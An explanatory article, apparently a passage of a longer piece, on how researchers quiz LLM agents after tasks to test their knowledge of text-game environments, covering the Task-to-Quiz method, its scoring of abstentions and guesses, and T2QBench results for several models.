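# Whether LLM agents understand their environments, and how quizzes can test it

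## What it means for an agent to know its environment

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in a loop: it reads an observation, chooses an action or a tool call, and reads the result. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a text game, a file system, a website or a code repository. An agent can finish a task while holding false beliefs about where things are, what condition they are in and what its own actions do. Most agent benchmarks record whether the agent finished the task. Another line of research tries to find out separately which of the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct.

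The question matters in practice because environments rarely come with written rules. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) points out that developers now run agents in browsers, operating systems, code repositories and robots without giving them the rules. An agent that has worked out the rules incorrectly may still complete the tasks it is tested on.

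### The loop and the environment

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. In the cycle that *Memorix* (2026) describes, the harness first fills the model's context window (the text the model reads before it writes) with instructions and earlier material. The model then writes a tool call. The harness intercepts the call, runs the matching function, file operation or shell command, and appends the result to the context window. The model reads the longer text and writes its next call. The record of observations and actions over one run is called a trajectory.

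A small text game can serve as an example environment. It has three rooms in a row, with a study to the west, a hall in the middle and a kitchen to the east. The player starts in the hall, where an iron key lies on the floor. The kitchen contains a brass key and a folded note, and the study contains a locked chest with an apple inside. Only the brass key fits the chest, which the player can learn by reading the note. The player's task, given in the game's opening text, is to fetch the apple from the locked chest in the study.

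Researchers usually describe such a setting as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the notation of Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, an environment $e$ and a task $g$ give

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, e), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, which is everything true of the environment at step $t$, whether or not the agent has seen it. The left-hand formula is the transition rule, which gives the next state from the current state and the action $a_t$. The middle formula gives the observation $o_t$, the part of the state that the agent sees. The right-hand formula is the agent's policy, which gives an action based on the task and the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$, because the agent has no other information about the state. The three-room game has no randomness,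 so each state and action lead to exactly one next state.

The main difficulty is that the observation $o_t$ leaves out parts of the state $s_t$. A player standing in the hall sees the iron key and two exits, but no mention of a brass key. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used generator of text games, gives the example of a player who finds a locked blue chest. What the player should do next depends on whether a blue key turned up several rooms ago, and the current room description leaves that out. The same problem occurs in ordinary software. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can change the state of a computer without producing any informative output. To act well, an agent therefore has to hold some belief about the parts it cannot see and revise it as observations arrive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*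 (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives this as the reason for starting any definition of a world model from this loop.

Knowing the state is different from knowing the rules, and TextWorld keeps the two apart in its code. A state there is a collection of facts. For the three-room game, a simplified version of the starting state would be:

```
at(player, hall)        at(iron key, hall)
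at(brass key, kitchen)  at(note, kitchen)
at(chest, study)        in(apple, chest)
locked(chest)           match(brass key, chest)
```

A rule has conditions on the left and a result on the right. Unlocking, written in the same style, looks like this for any key K, container C and room R:

```
at(player, R), at(C, R), carried(K), match(K, C), locked(C)  ->  closed(C)
```

If every fact on the left holds, the engine removes `locked(C)`, adds `closed(C)` and leaves the other facts unchanged. The chest is then unlocked but closed, and the player still has to open it. If the player tries the iron key, the `match` condition fails, nothing changes, and the game prints a refusal.

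"The chest is locked" is knowledge of the state, and "a locked chest needs its matching key" is knowledge of a rule. An agent can have either without the other. It may know how locks work but not that this chest has one, or it may have read that the chest is locked but keep typing "open chest" because it doesn't know that it needs the key.

"The brass key fits this chest" is harder to classify as state or rule. TextWorld stores it as a fact. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a system in which an agent builds up its own knowledge of an environment, stores knowledge of how the environment responds as claims of the form "when condition C holds, action A produces result Y". In that form, "using the brass key on the chest unlocks it" is a rule. The line between state and rule therefore depends partly on how a system records its knowledge, so it is useful to check where a given test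 draws it.

### Three senses of "world model"

This sort of knowledge is usually called a world model, a loose term that Zhu notes is applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, "text world model", as something that takes a state and a candidate action and describes the next state in text. According to the paper, many LLM agents have no explicit model of this kind and go straight from observation to action. For testing agents, it is more useful to define a world model broadly, as whatever in an agent lets it correctly answer questions about states and transition rules, even if nobody built a component for that purpose. The term can then refer to what the agent can state, what its choices rely on, or what its activations (the numbers a network computes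 between input and output) encode.

What an agent can state is the easiest kind of knowledge to test, because one only has to ask, but it can also be the least informative. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) quizzed LLM agents on the rules of a game about a shared risk, and notes that the questions ask for numbers printed in the prompt. Correct answers show that the agents read the rules, but not whether they can use them.

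The best evidence of what an agent's choices rely on is behaviour that habit cannot explain. In the classic case from animal psychology, Edward Tolman reported in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts this as evidence of a cognitive map. A rat that had only memorised a sequence of turns would have had no basis for a shortcut. But beliefs are hard to infer from choices alone, because a choice also depends on what the agent wants. An agent that walks past a brass key may not know that it opens a chest, or may not be trying to open the chest. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the agent's beliefs and preferences separately before checking whether its actions fit them.

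What the activations encode needs a more careful definition, because almost any fact can be dug out of a large network with a complicated enough tool. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, supply one. Let $w$ be the world, $\alpha(w)$ the observation of it that goes into the network, and $f_1(\alpha(w))$ the activations at some layer. The layer contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ (a linear one, say) for which

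$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified picture of the world. In the three-room game $\varphi(w)$ could be a single number, 1 if the chest is locked and 0 if it is not. The function $g$ is then a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the activations.

Under this definition, a network has not learned a fact if a function as simple as the probe could read it straight from the input. When the word "locked" is in the latest observation, a probe that recovers the lock's state may only be detecting the word. The same result is more informative if the chest was last mentioned ten steps ago and the player has turned a key since. The definition covers only states, not the effects of actions. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers alter the activations and check whether the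 output changes.

An agent may know its environment in some of these three senses but not others. It might recite the rule about matching keys and carry a readable trace of the right key in its activations, but still put the iron key in the lock. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a dispute over whether LLMs have world models at all, in which Yann LeCun holds that models that generate text one token at a time lack them in principle. Some of the disagreement may be about terminology. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention arguments in which they could not tell what people were disagreeing about.

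### Where the knowledge sits

An LLM agent can draw on knowledge from its weights, its context window or an external memory store. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) distinguishes these sources by how deeply the knowledge is embedded and by who decides to use it.

The weights are the numbers fixed in training. They supply general expectations, such as that keys open locks and that apples are portable, and only retraining changes them. This knowledge is often harder to inspect and to edit safely than knowledge stored outside the model, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models. It can also be wrong for a particular environment. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to synthesise a compound. The agent knows how to heat, purify and analyse samples, but it expects the compound to be stable up to 120 °C when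 it actually breaks down at 100 °C.

The context window holds the instructions and whatever the agent has seen in the current session. Designers often write rules into it by hand. In *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), the prompt for a TextWorld game includes the rules that a locked door needs a matching key, that the door stays closed after it is unlocked, and that matching items share an adjective, as with the "non-euclidean keycard" and the "non-euclidean safe". TextWorld keys always share an adjective with what they open, so an agent that knows this convention can say which key fits a red chest without having tried anything. In the three-room game, the keys' names don't show what they open, so the agent can answer correctly only by using the note, trying a key or guessing.

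An external store keeps information between sessions. Either the harness puts the relevant entries into the context window, or the agent fetches them itself. If the agent has to fetch them, it can act without the right answer even when the store contains it, because the agent may not decide to read that entry. Entries can also become outdated. Suppose an agent has saved "the brass key opens the chest", and in the next game somebody has changed the lock so that the iron key fits. The entry is now wrong, and an agent with no memory would do no worse. Wang and colleagues deal with this by keeping the evidence for each stored rule and withdrawing the rule when later observations contradict it.

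Current agents hold their knowledge of the environment in several places. A table in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) places facts about the world in the weights, where they are partly unreliable; the preconditions and effects of actions in written tool descriptions; and knowledge of how the environment responds in whatever the tools return. A tester who finds a false belief still has to find out which of these it came from, because the source determines the repair. A misleading tool description needs rewriting, while a false expectation in the weights needs retraining or something in the context to override it.

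### Two agents that fetch the apple

Now let two agents play the three-room game, each starting with an empty memory.

Agent A uses eight commands. It goes east to the kitchen, reads the note, takes the brass key, walks west twice to the study, unlocks the chest, opens it and takes the apple. Agent B ignores the note and uses nine. It takes the iron key in the hall and the brass key in the kitchen, walks to the study and tries the iron key, which doesn't work. It then unlocks the chest with the brass key, opens it and takes the apple. If B had tried the brass key first, it would have needed eight commands, the same as A.

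When the agents reached the chest, A knew which key fitted and B did not. Their task success rates don't reflect this difference, since both completed the task and scored 100 percent. Counting steps hardly helps either, because B's count depends on which key it tried first.

In a changed version of the task, a wrong key jams the lock for good. Both agents start again with their memories wiped, and neither is told about the change. A reads the note, uses the brass key and gets the apple without finding out that the lock can jam. B tries the iron key, jams the lock and fails. If B picks its first key at random, it will still succeed in half of its runs, so a single success would prove little even here. A tester would need many runs, and would first have to think of a change that penalizes guessing.

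By the end of the first game, B had seen the iron key fail and the brass key work. If its memory had not been wiped, that record would still have been in its context window, and B could have answered a question about the keys as well as A and gone straight to the brass key in the second game. Trying things out is a good way to learn an environment, but it becomes a weakness when the agent keeps nothing from the attempt or when the first mistake cannot be undone.

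An agent can also fail despite knowing its environment. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separate "doing" from "knowing" and point out that an agent with correct facts about an environment may still fail because it plans badly or the task is long. Suppose agent C reads the note, picks up the brass key and then runs out of moves in the hall. It scores zero, though it knows more about the chest than B did. A success rate groups A with B, even though A and C are more alike in what they know about the keys. Nor can anyone trying to improve these agents tell from the success rate that C needs help with planning and B needs a reason to read notes.

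Researchers have built several kinds of test to detect the difference. One generates quiz questions from facts about the environment and puts them to the agent after its run, as in Liu and colleagues' Task-to-Quiz method. Another places the agent in an environment with unfamiliar or hidden rules and sets new tasks that it can finish reliably only by working out those rules. In next-state prediction, the tester names an action, such as putting the iron key in the lock, and has the model state what the environment will look like afterwards. Tests of overall structure check whether an agent's many answers or moves are consistent with one possible world. They include questions that no single trajectory can settle, such as whether a given state can be reached at all. With probes, researchers try to read the state of the lock from the model's activations rather than from the agent's words or actions.

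## How a quiz is built from an environment and scored

Researchers were quizzing agents about their surroundings before agents used large language models. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) placed an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and asked it a question such as "What color is the car?" The agent saw only what was in front of it and had to move around until it could answer. A program generated the questions from a full description of each house. To generate "What room is the piano located in?", it listed the objects in the house, kept those that occur only once so that the question had a single answer, and looked up the piano's room. Das and colleagues also discarded questions with predictable answers, because an agent can memorise that refrigerators are almost always in kitchens.

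Many answers were still predictable after that filter. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested models that received the question but never saw the house. One of them looked up the closest question in the training data and gave its most common answer, which was right for 48.45 percent of the test questions. The best agent that moved through the house reached 53.58 percent when it started ten steps from the object and 44.32 percent when it started fifty steps away. An agent could therefore score in the forties without learning anything from the house.

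*Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text games made with TextWorld. Its dataset, QAit, has questions about where an object is, whether an object exists, and whether it has some attribute, such as being edible. The attribute questions replace object names with made-up words, so an agent asked "Is ghargh edible?" cannot rely on what it knows about food and has to find the ghargh and try to eat it.

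Yuan and colleagues also recorded whether an agent had gathered enough evidence by the time it answered. Agents that had trained on an unlimited supply of games with a fixed map answered only 22 to 28 percent of location questions correctly in new games. When the object was in view at the moment they stopped, they answered 100 percent correctly. So these agents could answer from what was in view but usually failed to find the object. On attribute questions, agents that trained on just a few games answered all of their training questions correctly while collecting almost none of the evidence, which means they had memorised the answers. Studies of the house task also score the search and the answer separately, according to *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), by reporting how far from the object the agent stopped and how often it answered correctly.

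In both tests, the agent knows the question before it starts and explores to answer it. In Task-to-Quiz, the agent sees the questions only after finishing the tasks, so the quiz measures what it learned while doing them.

### From a map to a set of tasks

Liu and colleagues build each environment through TextWorld's programming interface. Their code creates rooms, joins them by compass direction, places objects and adds the facts about locks and keys. Since every fact is set in the code, it can look up the right answer to any question about the starting state. The benchmark has ten easy, ten medium and ten hard environments. The easy ones have 3 to 5 rooms and 6 to 10 objects, and the hard ones have 16 to 20 rooms and 28 to 32 objects.

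TextWorld's generator places locks and keys at random, so a lock may block nothing that matters. Liu and colleagues add their own locks and keys afterwards. Their program finds which rooms the player can reach from the start, then locks 40 percent of the doors or containers while keeping the game solvable. It also adds distractors, which are objects and keys that the player can handle but that serve no purpose, such as the iron key in the three-room game.

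The program then looks for tasks that will lead an agent past as much of the environment as possible. For every reachable room and object, it writes one candidate task and computes a solution. The task's coverage is the rooms that the solution passes through and the objects that it uses. Choosing a few tasks that together cover everything is a version of the set cover problem, which Liu and colleagues solve greedily. The program repeatedly picks the task that covers the most new items until none remain. Objects and interactions count for more than rooms, so that the chosen tasks involve more than walking. The resulting set is small, but not always the smallest possible.

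Suppose each new room in the three-room game is worth 1 point and each new object 2 points. The solution to "fetch the apple" passes through all three rooms and uses the brass key, the chest and the apple, so it scores 9. "Open the chest" scores 7, and no other candidate scores higher than that. Once the program picks "fetch the apple", only the iron key and the note remain uncovered, so it adds "take the iron key" and "take the note". The agent plays the three tasks as separate games. The chest is locked again at the start of each game, but the agent's memory carries over.

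Coverage describes the computed solution, which an agent may not follow. The solver has all the facts, so it goes straight to the brass key. An agent that gets lost on the way to the kitchen sees much less than the task was designed to show.

### From facts to questions

Fixed templates turn each fact into one or more questions. Liu and colleagues give the example of `in(apple, kitchen)`, which yields both "Where is the apple?" and "Is the apple in the kitchen?" Every question belongs to one of five types:

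| Type | What it asks | Example from the three-room game | Evidence an agent would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where an object is | Where is the brass key? (kitchen) | It has entered the kitchen |
| Connectivity | Whether the player can go from one place to another | Does the hall connect to the kitchen? (yes) | It has walked between them |
| Direction | How places lie relative to each other | Which way is the study from the kitchen? (west) | It has been in both rooms |
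| Match | Which key fits which lock | Which key fits the chest? (brass key) | It has read the note or tried the key |
| Property | What hidden condition an object is in | Is the chest locked? (yes) | It has tried to open the chest |

The right-hand column lists prerequisite checkpoints. A checkpoint is the minimum an agent must have seen or done before a tester can expect it to know the answer. Liu and colleagues give the examples of location questions, which require the agent to have reached the room, and locked-box questions, which require it to have tried the lid. The other rows apply the same idea to the three-room game.

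After the run, the program compares the agent's trajectories with each question's checkpoints. If the agent has met them, the reference answer is the true fact; otherwise, it is "non-answerable". The same question can therefore have different reference answers for two agents in the same environment. For example, the reference answer to "Where is the brass key?" is "kitchen" for an agent that visited the kitchen but "non-answerable" for one that never left the hall. The second agent is wrong if it guesses "kitchen".

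Checkpoints are easy to get wrong because agents can learn the same fact in several ways. If the checkpoint for the matching question accepted only a trial of the key, an agent that had read the note but never reached the study would lose a mark despite answering correctly. Yuan and colleagues faced this problem in QAit when deciding whether an agent could know if an object was sharp. They accepted the outcome of an attempt to cut something with the object, but also a failed attempt to pick it up. Every sharp object in their games is portable, so one that can't be picked up isn't sharp.

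An agent can also learn about the environment from the task description. One task printed by Liu and colleagues tells the agent to recover a key from the floor of the canteen. The agent then knows where the key is without going there, but under the checkpoint for location questions it is not expected to know until it has reached the room. The opening text of the three-room game also mentions a locked chest in the study. A tester needs to count such text as evidence or leave what it reveals out of the quiz.

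### The two scores

Task-to-Quiz reports one score for the tasks and one for the quiz. The task success rate (TSR) is the share of tasks completed:

$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{T}|} \mathbb{I}_{\text{win}}(\zeta_i, \tau_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks, $\tau_i$ is one task and $\zeta_i$ is the agent's trajectory on it. The indicator $\mathbb{I}_{\text{win}}$ is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The environment understanding score (EUS) has the same form:

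$$\mathrm{EUS} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Q|} \mathbb{I}(\hat a_j = a_j^*), \qquad a_j^* = g(q_j, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{Z}).$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $\hat a_j$ is the agent's answer to question $q_j$, and $a_j^*$ is the reference answer. The function $g$ is the checkpoint procedure, which takes the question, the environment $\mathcal{E}$ and all the agent's trajectories $\mathcal{Z}$.

Liu and colleagues say the "non-answerable" label is meant to avoid penalizing agents for facts they had no chance to observe. This could mean that unanswerable questions are left out of the score, or that an agent gets a mark for recognising them. The second reading seems more likely, because the formula divides by the total number of questions and treats "non-answerable" as one more reference answer. The quiz prompt in the paper's appendix also supports this reading, since it tells the agent to reply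 "non-answerable" when the context does not settle a question. In a further analysis, the researchers separate each agent's correct answers to answerable questions from those to unanswerable ones, and note that models often get a question right by predicting "non-answerable".

Correct abstentions almost certainly count as correct answers in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The paper's public record links to no code, but the published percentages provide another way to check. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the scores by question type correspond to 382 correct answers out of 611 on location, 218 of 422 on connectivity, 185 of 405 on direction, 74 of 170 on matching and 129 of 359 on properties. These add up to 988 of 1,967, or 50.23 percent, which matches the paper's overall score, and 1,967 is the number of questions in the whole benchmark. Eleven of the twelve other combinations of model and memory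 system fit the same five totals. The exception is Qwen3-32B with its full history in context, perhaps because some answers in that run went unmarked. If unanswerable questions had been dropped, the totals would differ between agents, because the agents took different routes.

This scoring can give an agent that explores little a higher EUS than one that explores everything. Suppose an agent in the three-room game takes the iron key and never leaves the hall. It completes one of the three tasks, for a TSR of 0.33. It has met none of the checkpoints in the table, so if it answers "non-answerable" to all five questions, its EUS is 1.00. Another agent completes all three tasks and sees everything, but makes one mistake, placing the study east of the kitchen. Its EUS is 0.80. The first agent correctly judged what it had no way of knowing, but few people would say that it understands the environment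 better.

### An example with twenty questions

The same thing can happen with less extreme agents. For example, on a 20-question quiz, one agent, the full explorer, has seen enough to answer all 20 questions and gets 12 right. Another, the half explorer, has seen enough to answer 10, gets 5 of those right, and abstains on the 10 it cannot know.

| | Full explorer | Half explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it had the evidence to answer | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
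| Correct among those | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 5 of 10 (0.50) |
| Correct abstentions on the others | none possible | 10 of 10 (1.00) |
| Score if correct abstentions count | 12/20 = 0.60 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Score if unanswerable questions are dropped | 12/20 = 0.60 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Share of all 20 facts stated correctly | 12/20 = 0.60 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

The half explorer scores higher than the full explorer under the Task-to-Quiz rule, but lower if the tester drops the unanswerable questions. It knows less of the environment and is less accurate about the part it has seen. Its only advantage is that it recognises what it hasn't seen, and the full explorer had no chance to show this ability.

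The reason is easy to see in a formula. Let $c$ be the share of questions for which the agent has met the checkpoints, $p$ its accuracy on those, and $r$ its rate of correct abstention on the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{EUS} = c\,p + (1-c)\,r.$$

For the half explorer, this is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. If $p$ and $r$ stay the same while the agent explores more, the score changes in proportion to $p - r$, so an agent that abstains more reliably than it answers ($r > p$) lowers its score by exploring. Dropping the unanswerable questions removes this effect, but an agent can then earn a perfect score by entering one room and remembering it well.

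Any way of combining the three quantities has this problem, because they measure different abilities that need different fixes. If $c$ is low, the agent needs to explore more. If $p$ is low, the agent had the evidence but lost it or drew the wrong conclusion. If $r$ is low, the agent invents answers about places it has never been, which may be the most dangerous fault in an agent that deletes files. Testers should report all three, and the appendix analysis by Liu and colleagues partly does this by separating the two sources of correct answers.

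Coverage can also come from a measure that involves no quiz. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, let agents roam an environment for up to 100 steps without a task. They then compute

$$\mathrm{ECC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau_{\text{exp}}],$$

where $c_1, \ldots, c_M$ are facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as reachable rooms, important objects and ways to use them, and $\tau_{\text{exp}}$ is the exploration trajectory. They call it Exploration Checkpoint Coverage and report it separately from task success. The measure records that the agent came across a fact, not that it can still state the fact later, so it complements a quiz and can't replace one.

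Abstention also needs more than one figure, because an agent can abstain too seldom or too often, and the rate of correct abstention only reveals whether it abstains too seldom. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a study of when language models should decline to answer, counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as accurate, as Task-to-Quiz does. It also reports separately how often the model answered when it should have abstained and how often it declined. These figures show that instructions to abstain made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini needlessly decline 10 percent of answerable questions. The study also includes a test of 100 unanswerable questions, on which a program that always abstains would get full marks.

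### Guessing

Suppose an agent walked through the kitchen, saw the brass key, and has since lost the record of it. It has met the checkpoint, so the reference answer is "kitchen". The agent gets no credit if it admits that it cannot tell, but if it picks one of the three rooms at random, it is right a third of the time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that when a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. They argue that developers who tune models to such benchmarks train them to guess confidently when unsure.

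Task-to-Quiz only partly avoids the problem. Let $u$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that it lacks the evidence for a question, and let $q$ be the probability that its best guess is right if it has the evidence. Abstaining scores $u$ on average, and guessing scores $(1-u)q$. On a yes/no question where the agent has no idea of the answer, $q$ is one half, so abstaining scores higher only if $u$ is greater than one third. An agent with a good record of where it has been therefore scores best by abstaining on questions about rooms it never entered and guessing on those about rooms it has forgotten.

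Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer that is correct with probability $p$ then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point. At $t = 0.75$ it costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula), so a coin-flip guess on a yes/no question loses a point on average.

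With $t = 0.5$, and assuming every miss was a wrong answer, this rule gives the full explorer $12 - 8 = 4$ points on the 20 questions and the half explorer $5 - 5 = 0$. An agent that stays put and always abstains also gets 0, so it no longer ranks first. At $t = 0.75$, the two explorers get $-12$ and $-10$, so their order reverses. Both would have scored higher by abstaining more, and might have done so if they had known the threshold. A tester has to state the threshold before the quiz, because applying it afterwards penalises agents for not following a rule they were never given. The choice of rule matters even more when developers train on the score. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with different rewards for "I don't know" and found that the reward directly controls the trade-off between higher accuracy and fewer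 false answers.

Luck also inflates scores. If an agent knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $m$ equally likely options, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/m$. Solving for $k$ gives the usual correction for chance:

$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

If all 20 questions were yes/no, correcting for guessing would reduce the full explorer's 0.60 to 0.20 and the half explorer's 5 out of 10 to zero. Someone tossing a coin gets 12 or more of 20 right about a quarter of the time. For a location question with sixteen possible rooms, the correction is small. The same percentage therefore means different things for different question types, so a tester should correct each type before averaging them. Yuan and colleagues' agents scored about 0.5 on attribute questions in new games, which is about what guessing would give because every answer was yes or no. Without the correction,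 that score could be mistaken for partial knowledge.

The correction assumes blind guesses, but a language model can draw on what it has read about kitchens and keys. A better control is to give the same model the same questions and options without any trajectory, ask for its best guess, and mark it against the true facts. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test of situated awareness for models that process visual input, includes such a control, called "Blind LLM". If the control answers 40 percent correctly, an agent's score of 50 percent shows little learning. Made-up names, as in QAit, make prior knowledge less useful for guessing. It also helps to score a program that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "non-answerable". If a generator only turned true facts into yes/no questions, the first program would get all of them right.

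### Wording

The quiz prompt that Liu and colleagues print asks about the game's initial state. If it didn't specify this, many questions would be ambiguous, because the agent changes the environment as it works. After it fetches the apple, for example, the chest is unlocked and no longer contains the apple. An agent that overlooks the specification will give the current state and lose the mark, even if it has followed every change correctly. Questions about the initial state also don't test whether the agent keeps track of changes, since it can answer from its first look at each thing. A quiz could ask about both the initial and final states, making clear which one each question refers to.

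The same prompt gives conflicting instructions for yes/no questions. It tells the agent to answer only "yes" or "no", but a later line tells it to answer "non-answerable" if the context doesn't settle the question. An agent that takes the first instruction literally will never abstain on these questions, so it will lose marks on the unanswerable ones. Differences between models on unanswerable yes/no questions may therefore partly reflect how each model resolves the conflict. Offering "yes", "no" and "non-answerable" as three options would fix this.

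In the three-room game, "Where is the apple?" has two true answers, the chest and the study. QAit asks for the thing that most directly holds the object, so its answer would be "chest". Task-to-Quiz asks for "the location or room name", which is more ambiguous.

Questions can also reveal facts. "Is the chest locked?" reveals that there is a chest, and the list of options for the matching question shows which keys exist. If the agent sees all the questions at once, it can use one to answer another. For example, "Which key fits the chest in the study?" contains the answer to "Where is the chest?" Task-to-Quiz limits this by putting each question in its own prompt, together with whatever the agent's memory supplies. Seeing the questions before exploring would distort the results more, because the agent could then explore with the quiz in mind, as in the embodied tests.

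### Looking things up and acting again

The quiz measures different things depending on whether the agent may consult its log. The simplest agents that Liu and colleagues test keep their whole history in the context window, so they can refer to it during the quiz. Others rely on a memory system that stores selected notes, so the quiz also tests how well that system selected them.

An open-book quiz with simple questions is close to a reading test. Yuan and colleagues joined the observations from a sufficient trajectory into a single document and gave it to an ordinary reading-comprehension model. Without ever acting in the game, the model correctly answered 86.4 percent of location questions, 89.9 percent of existence questions and 93.2 percent of attribute questions. When the log is available, only questions that combine several observations are likely to be hard, such as the direction from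 one distant room to another.

Some agents keep an organised record instead of a raw log. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent can query a separate component about what is inside a container, and the component lists the objects seen there or reports that the agent hasn't searched it yet. An agent with access to this record during a quiz could abstain almost perfectly by repeating that report. This is a legitimate way to build a reliable agent, but the score measures the agent and its record together. The tester has to remove the record to measure what the model itself retains.

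A tester could also let the agent look at the environment again during the quiz. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) studies agents that may spend a step checking a stored belief against the environment instead of working on the task. It scores the accuracy of the agent's beliefs at the end of the run separately from task success, because steps spent checking leave fewer for the task. Letting the agent look again means the quiz measures whether it can find things out, which is often what a user cares about, rather than what it knew when it finished its tasks. The tester also has to update the checkpoints after every new action.

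### Marking the answers

Liu and colleagues use a program to compare each answer with the reference answer, with no human or language model involved, so the same answers always get the same score. However, the agent has to phrase its answer in a form the program can match. "On the kitchen floor" is a correct location for the brass key, but it does not match "kitchen". Liu and colleagues therefore prompt the agent for a structured reply and, for some questions, instruct it to copy one of the options exactly. An agent that knows the environment but formats its answers carelessly will still score too low.

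A language model acting as judge can accept different phrasings, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such judges sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct. A model used only to extract the chosen letter from a longer reply can also distort the score. The extraction prompt in *SAW-Bench* tells the model to pick a letter at random if no option fits. With four options, a quarter of the replies that contain no usable answer would then be marked correct, and an abstention phrased in free text would count as a guess. For simple facts such as rooms, directions and keys, a short list of accepted phrasings for each answer avoids both problems. A judge is more useful when the questions call for explanations, and the tester should then have people mark a sample of the same answers to see how often the judge is wrong.

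## What quizzes after a task have found

Liu and colleagues used Task-to-Quiz to build T2QBench, a benchmark with 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three open-weight models, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B. Each open-weight model ran in four set-ups, one with its full history in the context window and three with a memory system instead (Mem0, LangMem or A-MEM).

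| Model | Memory | TSR | EUS | Location | Connectivity | Direction | Match | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | not stated | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 43.53 | 35.93 |
| GLM-4.6 | Full history | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 38.24 | 35.65 |
| | Mem0 | 39.29 | 46.21 | 55.32 | 52.84 | 50.37 | 24.71 | 28.41 |
| | LangMem | 51.34 | 51.65 | 60.23 | 59.72 | 57.04 | 33.53 | 30.08 |
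| | A-MEM | 42.86 | 48.30 | 56.46 | 58.53 | 52.59 | 27.65 | 27.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Full history | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 49.41 | 27.58 |
| | Mem0 | 43.30 | 52.41 | 61.87 | 60.66 | 53.58 | 44.71 | 28.97 |
| | LangMem | 54.46 | 52.36 | 66.94 | 57.35 | 50.37 | 44.12 | 27.86 |
| | A-MEM | 45.54 | 54.55 | 66.94 | 59.00 | 56.05 | 46.47 | 30.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | Full history | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 44.30 | 43.65 |
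| | Mem0 | 18.30 | 54.96 | 56.63 | 66.82 | 58.52 | 36.47 | 42.90 |
| | LangMem | 27.68 | 56.63 | 61.37 | 67.77 | 57.28 | 37.06 | 44.01 |
| | A-MEM | 18.30 | 60.29 | 61.05 | 71.33 | 66.67 | 44.12 | 46.52 |

All figures are percentages. GPT-5.1 presumably also worked from its full history, since Liu and colleagues describe the memory systems as additions to the open models. Newer models have replaced all four, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published T2QBench results for their successors. Later studies with other quizzes cover newer models, and some separate causes that T2QBench mixes together.

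### Whether doing and knowing come apart

Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that "doing is different from knowing". The most striking case is Qwen3-32B, which completed 77 of the 224 tasks with its full history, half as many as GPT-5.1 (154). Yet Qwen3-32B had the highest quiz score of the four models, and GPT-5.1 had the lowest. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that Qwen3-32B knew the most about the environments it had been in, even though it completed the fewest tasks.

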